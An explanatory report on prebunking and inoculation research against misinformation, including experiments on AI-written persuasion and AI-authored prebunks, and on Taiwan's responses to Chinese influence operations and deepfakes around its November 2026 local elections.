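Before the European elections of June 2024, Google and its partners ran the largest prebunking campaign so far, which reached more than 120 million YouTube users. Its three videos covered scapegoating, decontextualisation and discrediting (attacking a person to avoid their argument). That autumn, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over (*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, 2026).

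Each participant watched one of the videos or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career, and then judged a series of posts. Every manipulative post had a non-manipulative counterpart on the same topic. One manipulative post told readers not to trust an economist on inflation because he had been fined for reckless driving, while its counterpart said that economists explain how recessions occur. Participants rated how manipulative each post was and picked the technique it used from a list that included "None of the above".

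The table gives the effects of the 50-second videos in standard deviations, a unit in which researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Video | Rating manipulative posts as worse than sound ones | Naming the technique in manipulative posts | Choosing "None of the above" for sound posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | +0.08 | +0.36 | −0.20 |
| Decontextualisation | +0.10 | +0.32 | −0.19 |
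| Discrediting | +0.12 | +0.21 | −0.13 |

Viewers became better at naming manipulation techniques in posts that used them, but worse at recognising that a sound post contained none. Biddlestone and colleagues also report effects of up to 0.38 on "technique discernment", the percentage of correct answers on manipulative posts minus the percentage on sound ones. Extra mistakes about sound posts therefore raise the score. Somebody who went from 50% correct on both kinds of post to 60% on manipulative posts and 40% on sound ones would gain 20 points while making just as many mistakes as before.

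The ratings in the first column are a better guide. They show an effect of roughly 0.15 to 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale, which held up in only some of the countries when the researchers analysed each separately. Participants judged the posts straight after watching, so the surveys can't show how long this small effect lasts.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Critics have long suspected that prebunking teaches people to distrust everything. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar operators, offers a way to check. It separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer rather than the other, according to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. A radar operator who reports every blip as an aircraft will never miss an aircraft, but is no better at telling aircraft from other blips.

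The usual measure of telling things apart is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of manipulative posts flagged) − z(share of sound posts flagged)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 80% becomes 0.84. The figures below are invented to show how d′ behaves.

| Invented case | Manipulative posts flagged | Sound posts flagged | d′ |
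|---|---|---|---|
| Before the video | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Afterwards, if people only grow more suspicious | 80% | 40% | 1.09 |
| Afterwards, if people grow more discerning | 80% | 30% | 1.37 |

If a study showed people only manipulative posts, their scores would improve by the same ten points whether they had become better at recognising manipulation or just more suspicious of everything. The Instagram quiz has this weakness. It tested a single manipulative headline, so a user who had learned to call everything manipulative would have passed.

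The psychologist Tom Stafford describes the dispute over inoculation in *Helping people spot misinformation*. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier inoculation experiments and found that participants had become more suspicious of all news but no better at telling true from false. A year later Hoes and colleagues found the same pattern in data they collected themselves.

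Van der Linden was among those who replied. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more gullible overall.

That is a much larger body of evidence than the critics had. But all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group, and Stafford points out that pooling them would not remove a flaw they share. If the group's test items were unusually obvious fakes, for instance, people could learn to spot those without getting any better at spotting real propaganda. He still thinks the reanalysis makes it more likely that inoculation works. That seems right, though the same result from an independent team using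 real propaganda would be stronger evidence than another dozen experiments from this group.

The EU surveys gave mixed evidence on whether prebunking makes people more suspicious in general. People who watched the videos rated non-manipulative posts as no more manipulative than the control group did, but they more often said that those posts used a manipulation technique. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the list of answers may have confused people because it included techniques that the videos had not covered.

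This statistical dispute matters for defending against influence operations. Russia's Internet Research Agency wanted to spread distrust as well as particular beliefs, and a defence that made people doubt sound reporting would help spread that distrust.

### From spotting to sharing

Recognising manipulation is useful mainly if it changes what people believe or share. The evidence on sharing is weak. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies and found that inoculation made people believe misinformation less and accurate information more, but did not reliably reduce their intention to share misinformation. In the EU surveys, all the videos made people more willing to share sound posts. Only one made them less willing to share manipulative posts, by a tiny amount, and the long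 scapegoating video made them slightly more willing to share such posts.

Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, measured what people posted. In two Twitter campaigns, in 2021 and 2022, they targeted 967,640 users with either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. Neither campaign meaningfully changed what users posted. In the first, about 0.47% of each group's posts with links pointed to unreliable sites.

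This does not show that the video failed, because Twitter's privacy rules and limited delivery meant that only about 7.5% of the targeted users could have seen either video. The researchers also found that they could get statistically significant effects in opposite directions by changing the number of hours they counted. A field trial like this deserves some scepticism if it reports only a single, conveniently chosen time window.

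### Warnings about AI

None of these trials tested text that an AI had written to persuade people. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested such text in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, which reports two experiments with 1,223 participants. They had ChatGPT write a one-sided article, which they then edited, in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Some participants saw the article attributed to a human author, "Alex Kennedy", and others saw it attributed to ChatGPT. A control group read about a retired radio host.

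The article influenced readers' reasoning about economics, and in the first experiment it made no significant difference whether they thought a person or ChatGPT had written it. Some participants had first read a warning that AI can reproduce human biases and invent things. They trusted AI-generated information less in general, but the article influenced them about as much as it did everyone else. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no effect either. In the second experiment, debunking the article afterwards reduced its influence, and combining the warning with the debunking removed it completely.

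The warning covered only the source, not trickle-down economics or the article's arguments, so the study did not test inoculation against the claim itself. People can distrust chatbots and still find a particular argument sensible.

The comparison of bylines matters most for covert operations, because a covert operator would put a human name on an AI-written article and readers would have little chance of noticing. Spearing and colleagues cite an experiment by Heppell and colleagues in which people were only 59% accurate at detecting AI-generated misinformation about the war in Ukraine, and tended to assume that a human had written it. The byline comparison also suggests that labels on AI-generated text, which the EU's AI Act requires in some cases, may do little to make the text less persuasive. Debunking does not depend on knowing who wrote an article, so it should also work when AI authorship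 is hidden, as long as somebody notices the article and the correction reaches its readers.

A conversation gives the AI more opportunity to persuade, and a warning can matter more there. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes means one fewer job for a US citizen. ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it in three short rounds.

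Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Other participants first read that ChatGPT's training data was slanted against their own party, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the other side. Their agreement fell by only 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. A general warning that AI systems can be biased made no difference. In the transcripts, participants who had received the partisan warning wrote more and argued back more.

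ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and to argue for the consensus among academic economists, so the warning made people more resistant to information that was accurate by that standard. It reduced the share who abandoned their misconception from 34% to 22%. The experiment had no condition in which the AI argued for something false, so it cannot show whether such warnings help people resist bad arguments more than good ones.

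It also does not show that a warning would work against a covert persuader. These participants knew they were talking to ChatGPT and could think of it as belonging to the other party. The Iranian accounts described earlier posed as residents of American cities, and an operator could just as easily give them the politics of the people they talk to. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite work by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people took it for a human, so hiding the AI does not seem to stop it from persuading. Exposing a covert account might reduce its influence, as the partisan warning reduced ChatGPT's, but that is a guess, and nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's effect survived the warning.

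### Prebunks written by AI

AI can also write the prebunks. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, including van der Linden, 2026) tested this on 5,432 registered US voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote prebunks of rumours about non-citizens voting or about dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. Most participants discussed the material with a chatbot, and about one in nine read it as an article. The control group received AI-written material on other election topics. Everyone then read published articles that promoted the rumours.

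The prebunks lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the control group. When the researchers contacted 4,385 of the participants again after the election, the difference was still 0.20 points. These effects are small, but the study tested real rumours at the height of a campaign, and the prebunks worked on Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. Confidence in the national election also rose by 0.16 points at first. The researchers could no longer detect that gain after the election, partly because Republicans' confidence jumped once they had won.

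The prebunks also lowered belief in the rumours that a participant's material had not covered, by 0.48 points immediately and 0.44 later. This may mean that protection can spread to new falsehoods, at least within one subject, but it could also mean that people had become quicker to dismiss any story about election problems, including true ones. The study's two main measures, belief in false rumours and confidence in elections, cannot distinguish between these explanations.

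The chatbot did not clearly outperform the article at reducing belief in the rumours, although too few people read the article to rule out a modest difference. If the two are about equally effective, a government or newspaper could use the cheaper article and have editors check it once, instead of supervising thousands of conversations.

Prebunks like these should work equally well whoever spreads the rumour, including a covert AI, because they rebut the claim without referring to its source. But GPT-4o needed articles endorsing the rumours before it could write the prebunks. AI can shorten the time between spotting a rumour and answering it, but the rumour still has to be spotted before most voters have heard it.

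## What has Taiwan done, and what do the results show?

Taiwan has had more practice than most countries at spotting rumours early. The Chinese government claims the island as its territory and refuses to deal with the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which it calls separatist. The main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), favours closer ties with China. Taiwanese politicians can therefore also use claims about Chinese manipulation against their domestic rivals.

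### What the intelligence agency counts

The Taipei Times reported that the National Security Bureau, Taiwan's main intelligence agency, recorded 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 in 2024, and 2.314 million pieces of disinformation, up from 2.159 million. An April 2026 report to legislators, also covered by the Taipei Times, listed about 13,000 suspicious accounts and 860,000 disputed messages. The bureau's count for the first nine months of 2026 passed 2.5 million, about 48% more than a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections* (2026).

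In 2025 the number of accounts grew by 62% and the number of messages by only 7%. Perhaps analysts got better at finding accounts, or operators opened many that they hardly used.

It is also unclear what the bureau counts as one item. English-language reports call the items "disinformation", "disputed" or "controversial", and a disputed message need not be false. Press accounts do not explain who classified the items, or whether a thousand copies of one post count once or a thousand times. The Taipei Times says that generative AI produced the 860,000 messages, but does not explain how analysts could tell.

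The bureau passed about 3,200 of the 2.314 million items from 2025, or roughly one in 700, to other government agencies for a response. That number may be a better guide than the total to how many items seemed to need an answer. None of these figures measures how many people saw the material or whether it persuaded anyone.

### State bodies and their contractors

The bureau also describes how Chinese state bodies and private companies divide the work. The table combines the Taipei Times report on 2025 with Focus Taiwan's *China uses fake news sites, accounts to spread misinformation against Taiwan* (2026).

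| Task | State bodies | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data on Taiwanese politicians, their contacts and their views on China | Cyberspace Administration, Ministry of State Security, the military's Political Work Department | Technology companies |
| Building fake news sites | Central Publicity Department, Ministry of Public Security | The marketing firms Haixunshe, Haimai and Huya |
| Running Facebook pages that attract followers with clickbait and later turn to politics | None named | Wubianjie Group |
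| Managing databases of paid commentators and automated accounts | Cyberspace Administration, United Front Work Department, the army's Cyberspace Force | Technology companies |

Some operations require hacking as well as marketing skills. During Chinese military exercises in April 2025, hackers took over more than a dozen accounts on PTT, a long-established Taiwanese online bulletin board, and used them to claim that China had blockaded the island's gas shipments. Other users had less reason to suspect these accounts than newly created ones.

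The bureau mostly publishes conclusions rather than evidence, but outsiders have found some support for them. The leaked GoLaxy documents describe technology of the kind in the first and last rows. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm (a site that mass-produces low-quality articles) that still contained a line from an AI prompt, an instruction to rewrite the text in Traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers in at most 500 words. The operators deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history.

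### Fact-checkers, researchers and a cartoon

Volunteers from g0v, a Taiwanese community of civic-minded programmers, started the fact-checking service Cofacts in 2016. It runs a chatbot on LINE, the messaging app that most Taiwanese use. Users forward a suspicious message to the chatbot, which searches a public database for a match. If there is none, volunteers can research the claim and write an answer. Because users submit the messages themselves, Cofacts can check rumours from private chats, which outsiders cannot monitor.

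The Taiwan FactCheck Center, a non-profit founded in 2018, does similar work with professional staff. Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman of Cornell University compared Cofacts with professional services in 2023 and found that the volunteers were often faster and about as accurate.

After the January 2024 presidential election, a video circulated that appeared to prove fraud by showing a poll worker recording a vote for the wrong candidate. MyGoPen, another fact-checking service, established that somebody had cut the video short. Observers in the room had noticed the mistake, and the staff had corrected it. Warnings about AI don't cover this kind of falsehood, because the footage was real.

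Research groups look for networks of accounts instead of individual claims. Before the November 2026 local elections, the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab worked with Vanderbilt University to find accounts whose language, tone and choice of words seemed artificial. Some had posted provocative AI-generated images on Instagram for months before they introduced politics on Threads, Meta's text-based platform, according to webindia123's *US report flags China's use of AI personas in Taiwan's local elections* (2026), which summarises a *New York Times* article. Others seemed to support the DPP but interacted with pro-China accounts, which helped amplify them. The researchers found no evidence of messages tailored to people with particular views, a technique GoLaxy had been exploring. The second of Waltzman's six steps, finding out who is susceptible to what, therefore remains unproven in Taiwan,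 where one would most expect to see it.

The government also answers rumours itself, preferably within hours and in a form that people want to share. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a rumour that making face masks would use up the raw material for toilet paper set off panic buying. Premier Su Tseng-chang published a cartoon of himself wiggling his backside, with a caption saying that everyone has only one and an explanation that the two products use different materials. The panic soon ended, and the cartoon probably helped, though panic buying also tends to slow once people have stocked up.

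### Warning people about deepfakes

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024, began warning the public about deepfakes in 2022 and continued to do so before the January 2024 election. Tang had a deepfake of the minister's own face made on an ordinary laptop and showed people how it worked. Tang has since argued in interviews that deepfakes had little influence on the election because people were expecting them.

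Nobody appears to have measured whether the warnings worked. There was no comparison group that missed them, and no survey tested whether people had become better at telling real recordings from fake ones. At least some of the fake videos also had too small an audience to have much influence, with or without warnings. During that campaign Spamouflage, the China-aligned network described earlier, used AI-generated news presenters to promote a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Jao cites an analysis by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, which found that these videos got practically no engagement from real users.

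Tang's demonstration contained two of the three parts of an inoculation, a forewarning and an example, but it could not refute a particular claim in advance. It may also have a drawback. Jao points to the "liar's dividend", the advantage that people gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. For example, a politician caught on a real recording could more easily deny it to an audience that had learned to doubt recordings.

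### What the law covers

The Anti-Infiltration Act, which took effect in January 2020, makes it a crime to campaign for a candidate or donate to one on the instructions of, or with money from, an "infiltration source". The term covers the government and parties of a hostile foreign power and the organisations they control. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of NT$10 million (roughly US$300,000). People remain free to agree with Beijing, and prosecutors have to prove that the instructions or money came from such a source. The law therefore suits cases with a bank transfer and a named recipient, but it hardly helps against an anonymous account in another country.

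In 2023 legislators added rules on deepfakes to the election laws. The rules define a deepfake as a fabricated portrayal of a person's words or actions that others could mistake for real. Candidates who find one of themselves can ask the police to examine it, and if the police confirm that it is fake, platforms must remove it within two days of a request. Someone who spreads such a deepfake to influence the election result can go to prison for up to seven years, compared with five for other election falsehoods.

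For the 2026 elections, the digital ministry put the removal requests online. 三立新聞網's *AI深偽沈伯洋聲音！數發部與Meta「73分鐘」通報＋下架假訊息*, a report by a Taiwanese television news service, describes one from Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor of Taipei. At 11:43 on 5 November, his campaign reported a video that faked his voice. The ministry checked the request in three minutes, and Meta removed the video at 12:56. His office praised the 73-minute response, but that count began only after the police had issued their forensic report, so the time from the first sighting to removal was longer. That total time matters more for how many people saw the video.

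The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 2024 requires large advertising platforms to verify who places an advertisement, show who commissioned and paid for it, and disclose AI-generated images of people. If a platform breaks these rules and somebody loses money, it can be liable for the loss together with the advertiser. In 2025 the digital ministry fined Meta NT$1 million over advertisements that lacked the required information.

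In 2022 the National Communications Commission drafted a broader law, the Digital Intermediary Services Act, partly modelled on the EU's Digital Services Act. It would have let government agencies ask a court to restrict unlawful content and have platforms attach warnings to disputed posts while the court decided. Critics objected that officials could label a post before any judge had ruled on it. The commission shelved the draft after a few weeks, and it never reached the legislature.

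### Is fraud a good model?

Tang and others see the anti-fraud rules as a way to counter influence operations without repeating that mistake. The rules require checking only whether the person who paid for an advertisement is who they claim to be, not what the advertisement says. The platform also has a financial reason to check. Tang has said that scam advertisements impersonating well-known people fell by more than 90%.

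The rules would work well against some operations. In March 2026 Meta described a network from China that had posed as a legitimate advertiser and spent about $15,000, partly in Hong Kong dollars and Chinese yuan, while criticising Taiwan's governing party. An identity check could have stopped it, unless the operators had found a Taiwanese person to pose as the advertiser. Foreign-funded campaign advertisements are already illegal in Taiwan, so checking who pays for them helps to enforce the ban.

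But most of the activity before the 2026 elections came from fake accounts that posted for free and did not place advertisements. Extending identity checks to every user would catch more of these accounts, but it would also reduce anonymity, as described earlier.

Liability is even harder to transfer from fraud to political persuasion. A victim of fraud can report the crime and prove a loss of, say, NT$500,000. A voter who changed her mind after reading a stranger's post has usually suffered no loss that a court could recognise, and the post may have been legal. Without an identifiable victim, someone else, probably the government, would have to decide which persuasion was harmful.

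In December 2025 the Interior Ministry used the fraud law to block the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu for a year, citing more than 1,700 fraud cases. The KMT called the block a restriction on free expression. The decision looked political to the ministry's opponents even though the ministry could point to victims and losses. An order based on "manipulation" would have far less evidence to support it.

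So the model works for advertising, where there is a contract and a payment. The narrower lesson for ordinary posts, which the EU has also drawn, is to look for deception about who is speaking.

### The elections of November 2026

Taiwan elected its mayors, county chiefs and thousands of lower officials on 28 November 2026. The National Security Bureau's April report had predicted deepfakes, fake opinion polls, illegal betting rings and subsidised trips to China. In October, security officials added accounts with false identities to the list and said the government was using prebunking, according to 三立新聞網.

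Much of this forecast came true. Police referred 227 election-betting cases to prosecutors, and fabricated polls were among the common types of falsehood they recorded. But the forecast was hard to get wrong, because Taiwanese candidates and gamblers can fabricate polls and bet on elections without help from Beijing.

The clearest evidence of AI-generated material came from an investigation by BBC Verify and the Taiwanese outlet The Reporter, summarised in *九合一選舉倒數！BBC、《報導者》揭中國利用AI深偽技術介選台灣* (洪, 2026). It found that a network had published more than 500 fake videos over the past year, most with the watermark "noxparable" or from accounts of that name. The videos drew tens of millions of views, more than half of them in the last four months before the vote. One put Puma Shen's face on a man taking drugs. Another claimed that President Lai Ching-te held an American green card and would abandon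 Taiwan in a war, which his office denied. Others were plain mockery, such as one showing Lai in a McDonald's uniform.

The 2023 deepfake rules are poorly suited to this material. Lai and Tsai, two of the main targets, were not standing for election, so they could not use the removal procedure for candidates. The rules' definition of a deepfake also excludes videos that nobody could mistake for real.

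The investigators linked some accounts to a Chinese company called Borderless, almost certainly the Wubianjie Group from the bureau's report, since "wubianjie" means "borderless". Many accounts that claimed to be in Taiwan showed locations in mainland China or Hong Kong and used simplified characters instead of the traditional ones used in Taiwan. They also posted mainly during office hours. Together, this evidence makes a Chinese origin likely, although the posting hours alone would fit a Taipei advertising agency equally well.

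Taiwanese officials separately flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026). One government report covered 2,400 accounts, which fell into 27 clusters with similar names, and 74% of them gave China as their location. An official described accounts that chatted about fortune-telling, then attacked candidates and said they were too disappointed to vote. Meta removed the accounts but said that none had posted about the election and most had no followers.

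Both descriptions could be true of different accounts. The officials had also reported about 260 accounts that spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, with 2.35 million interactions, or about 1,100 per video. After the election, Doublethink Lab found that posts from 100 suspected China-linked accounts had attracted more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). As with Storm-1516 in Europe, a small part of the activity seems to get most of the attention, so the total number of fake accounts is a poor measure of the danger. View counts also don't show how many people saw the posts, and Taiwan has only about 23 million people.

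### What the police found

By the end of the campaign, police had handled 316 cases of election disinformation and referred 188 of them, involving 249 people, to prosecutors (林, 2026, *選舉期間警受理假訊息316案 移送188件、多集中FB與Threads*). Police counted 21 deepfake cases, 13 of which involved the election law.

Most of this was probably local mud-slinging. 中央社, Taiwan's national news agency, reports in *全國選舉假訊息共受理251件 直轄市長占14件* (2026) that police had recorded 251 cases by 16 November. Of these, 78 involved village and neighbourhood chiefs and only 14 involved the mayors of the six largest cities. Beijing probably has little interest in who runs a village of a few thousand people. Online cases had risen by 79% since the 2022 elections, from 95 to 170.

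Police referred only nine cases of foreign interference, involving 47 people, 三立新聞網 reported. Interference may have been more common than this suggests, because foreign operators are difficult to identify and harder to arrest. When police traced accounts that had spread alleged sexual images of a candidate, they reached servers in South Korea, India and Singapore that the operators had used to hide their identity.

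The election commission ran advertisements in November warning voters about deepfakes. As with Tang's earlier warnings, there is no published measurement of their effect.

### Did it change the result?

The KMT won 11 of the 22 top posts, the DPP won 10 and an independent won one. The DPP doubled its total from 2022 and won more votes than the KMT, 48.0% to 46.9%, according to Sondagio's *Taiwan local elections 2026 results* (2026). The DPP had last won the popular vote in local elections in 2014. Turnout in the six largest cities was 65%, up from about 60% in 2022, so if the fake accounts were meant to keep people at home, they did not visibly reduce turnout.

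The DPP did well although the campaign was directed mainly against it. It might have done better without the campaign, or the attacks might have helped it by rallying its supporters. Shen, the most prominent target, lost by eight points in Taipei, which the DPP has not won since 1994. Ko Chih-en, a KMT candidate whom the fake videos flattered, lost by seven in Kaohsiung. Wu (2026), in *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*, reports that voters focused more on local matters such as welfare than they do in presidential elections.

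Effects too small to notice in national totals can also matter in close local races. In Yunlin the DPP's candidate won by 173 votes, and a court was due to start a recount on 7 December. An operation that changed the minds of one voter in a thousand would be too small for any poll to detect, but it could still decide such a race for either side.

Several specialists think influence operations mainly aim to create distrust, which a search for changed votes would miss. *Tackling doubt and distrust* (Chew, 2026) describes material that seemed to favour a candidate but may have been meant to embarrass him. One fake film poster showed Taipei's KMT mayor, Chiang Wan-an, as a gunman eliminating his opponents. His office denied making it and went to the police. If distrust is the aim, the proper test would track trust in elections among people who saw the material and similar people who did not.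 Nobody seems to have done this in Taiwan.

### Whose warning is it?

The KMT has long accused the DPP of "painting it red", meaning treating opponents as agents of Beijing. The National Security Bureau answers to the president, who leads the DPP. When the bureau warns before an election that China is attacking the governing party, the warning also implies that China would like the opposition to win, so it can help the DPP even if it is accurate.

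The charge extends to civil society. Puma Shen co-founded and chaired Doublethink Lab before becoming a DPP legislator and then the party's candidate in Taipei. He no longer runs the group, and it worked with an outside partner, Vanderbilt, but KMT voters can reasonably ask for evidence beyond the group's own claims.

They can cite the Threads episode. Eight days before the vote, anonymous officials told Reuters that thousands of accounts were trying to influence the election, but Meta, which could see all the account data, said that none had posted about the election. Meta has reasons to play down the problem, but the government should still have published the posts that supported its claim.

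Tsai gave the government's basic answer when the KMT opposed the Anti-Infiltration Act, saying that the law targeted covert direction from abroad and not ordinary exchanges with China. Findings by the BBC and Vanderbilt, which are independent of the DPP, support the government more directly because they broadly agree with the bureau's. The bureau has also reported activity around the KMT's own leadership race in October 2025. After a prominent KMT figure complained of foreign interference, the bureau said it had found more than 1,000 TikTok videos about the race, as well as YouTube accounts that were mostly based abroad.

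Jao makes a different criticism, that Taiwan's measures concentrate on identifying fake content and neglect how networks distribute it. The reports to Meta in November were a step towards tackling distribution. The Interior Ministry's plans after the election cover both distribution and content. It wants to study identity checks and the compulsory removal of false content other than deepfakes. Compulsory removal would revive the argument that stopped the 2022 bill. The KMT and its allies hold a majority in the legislature, so neither measure can become law unless the opposition trusts the government enough to vote for it.
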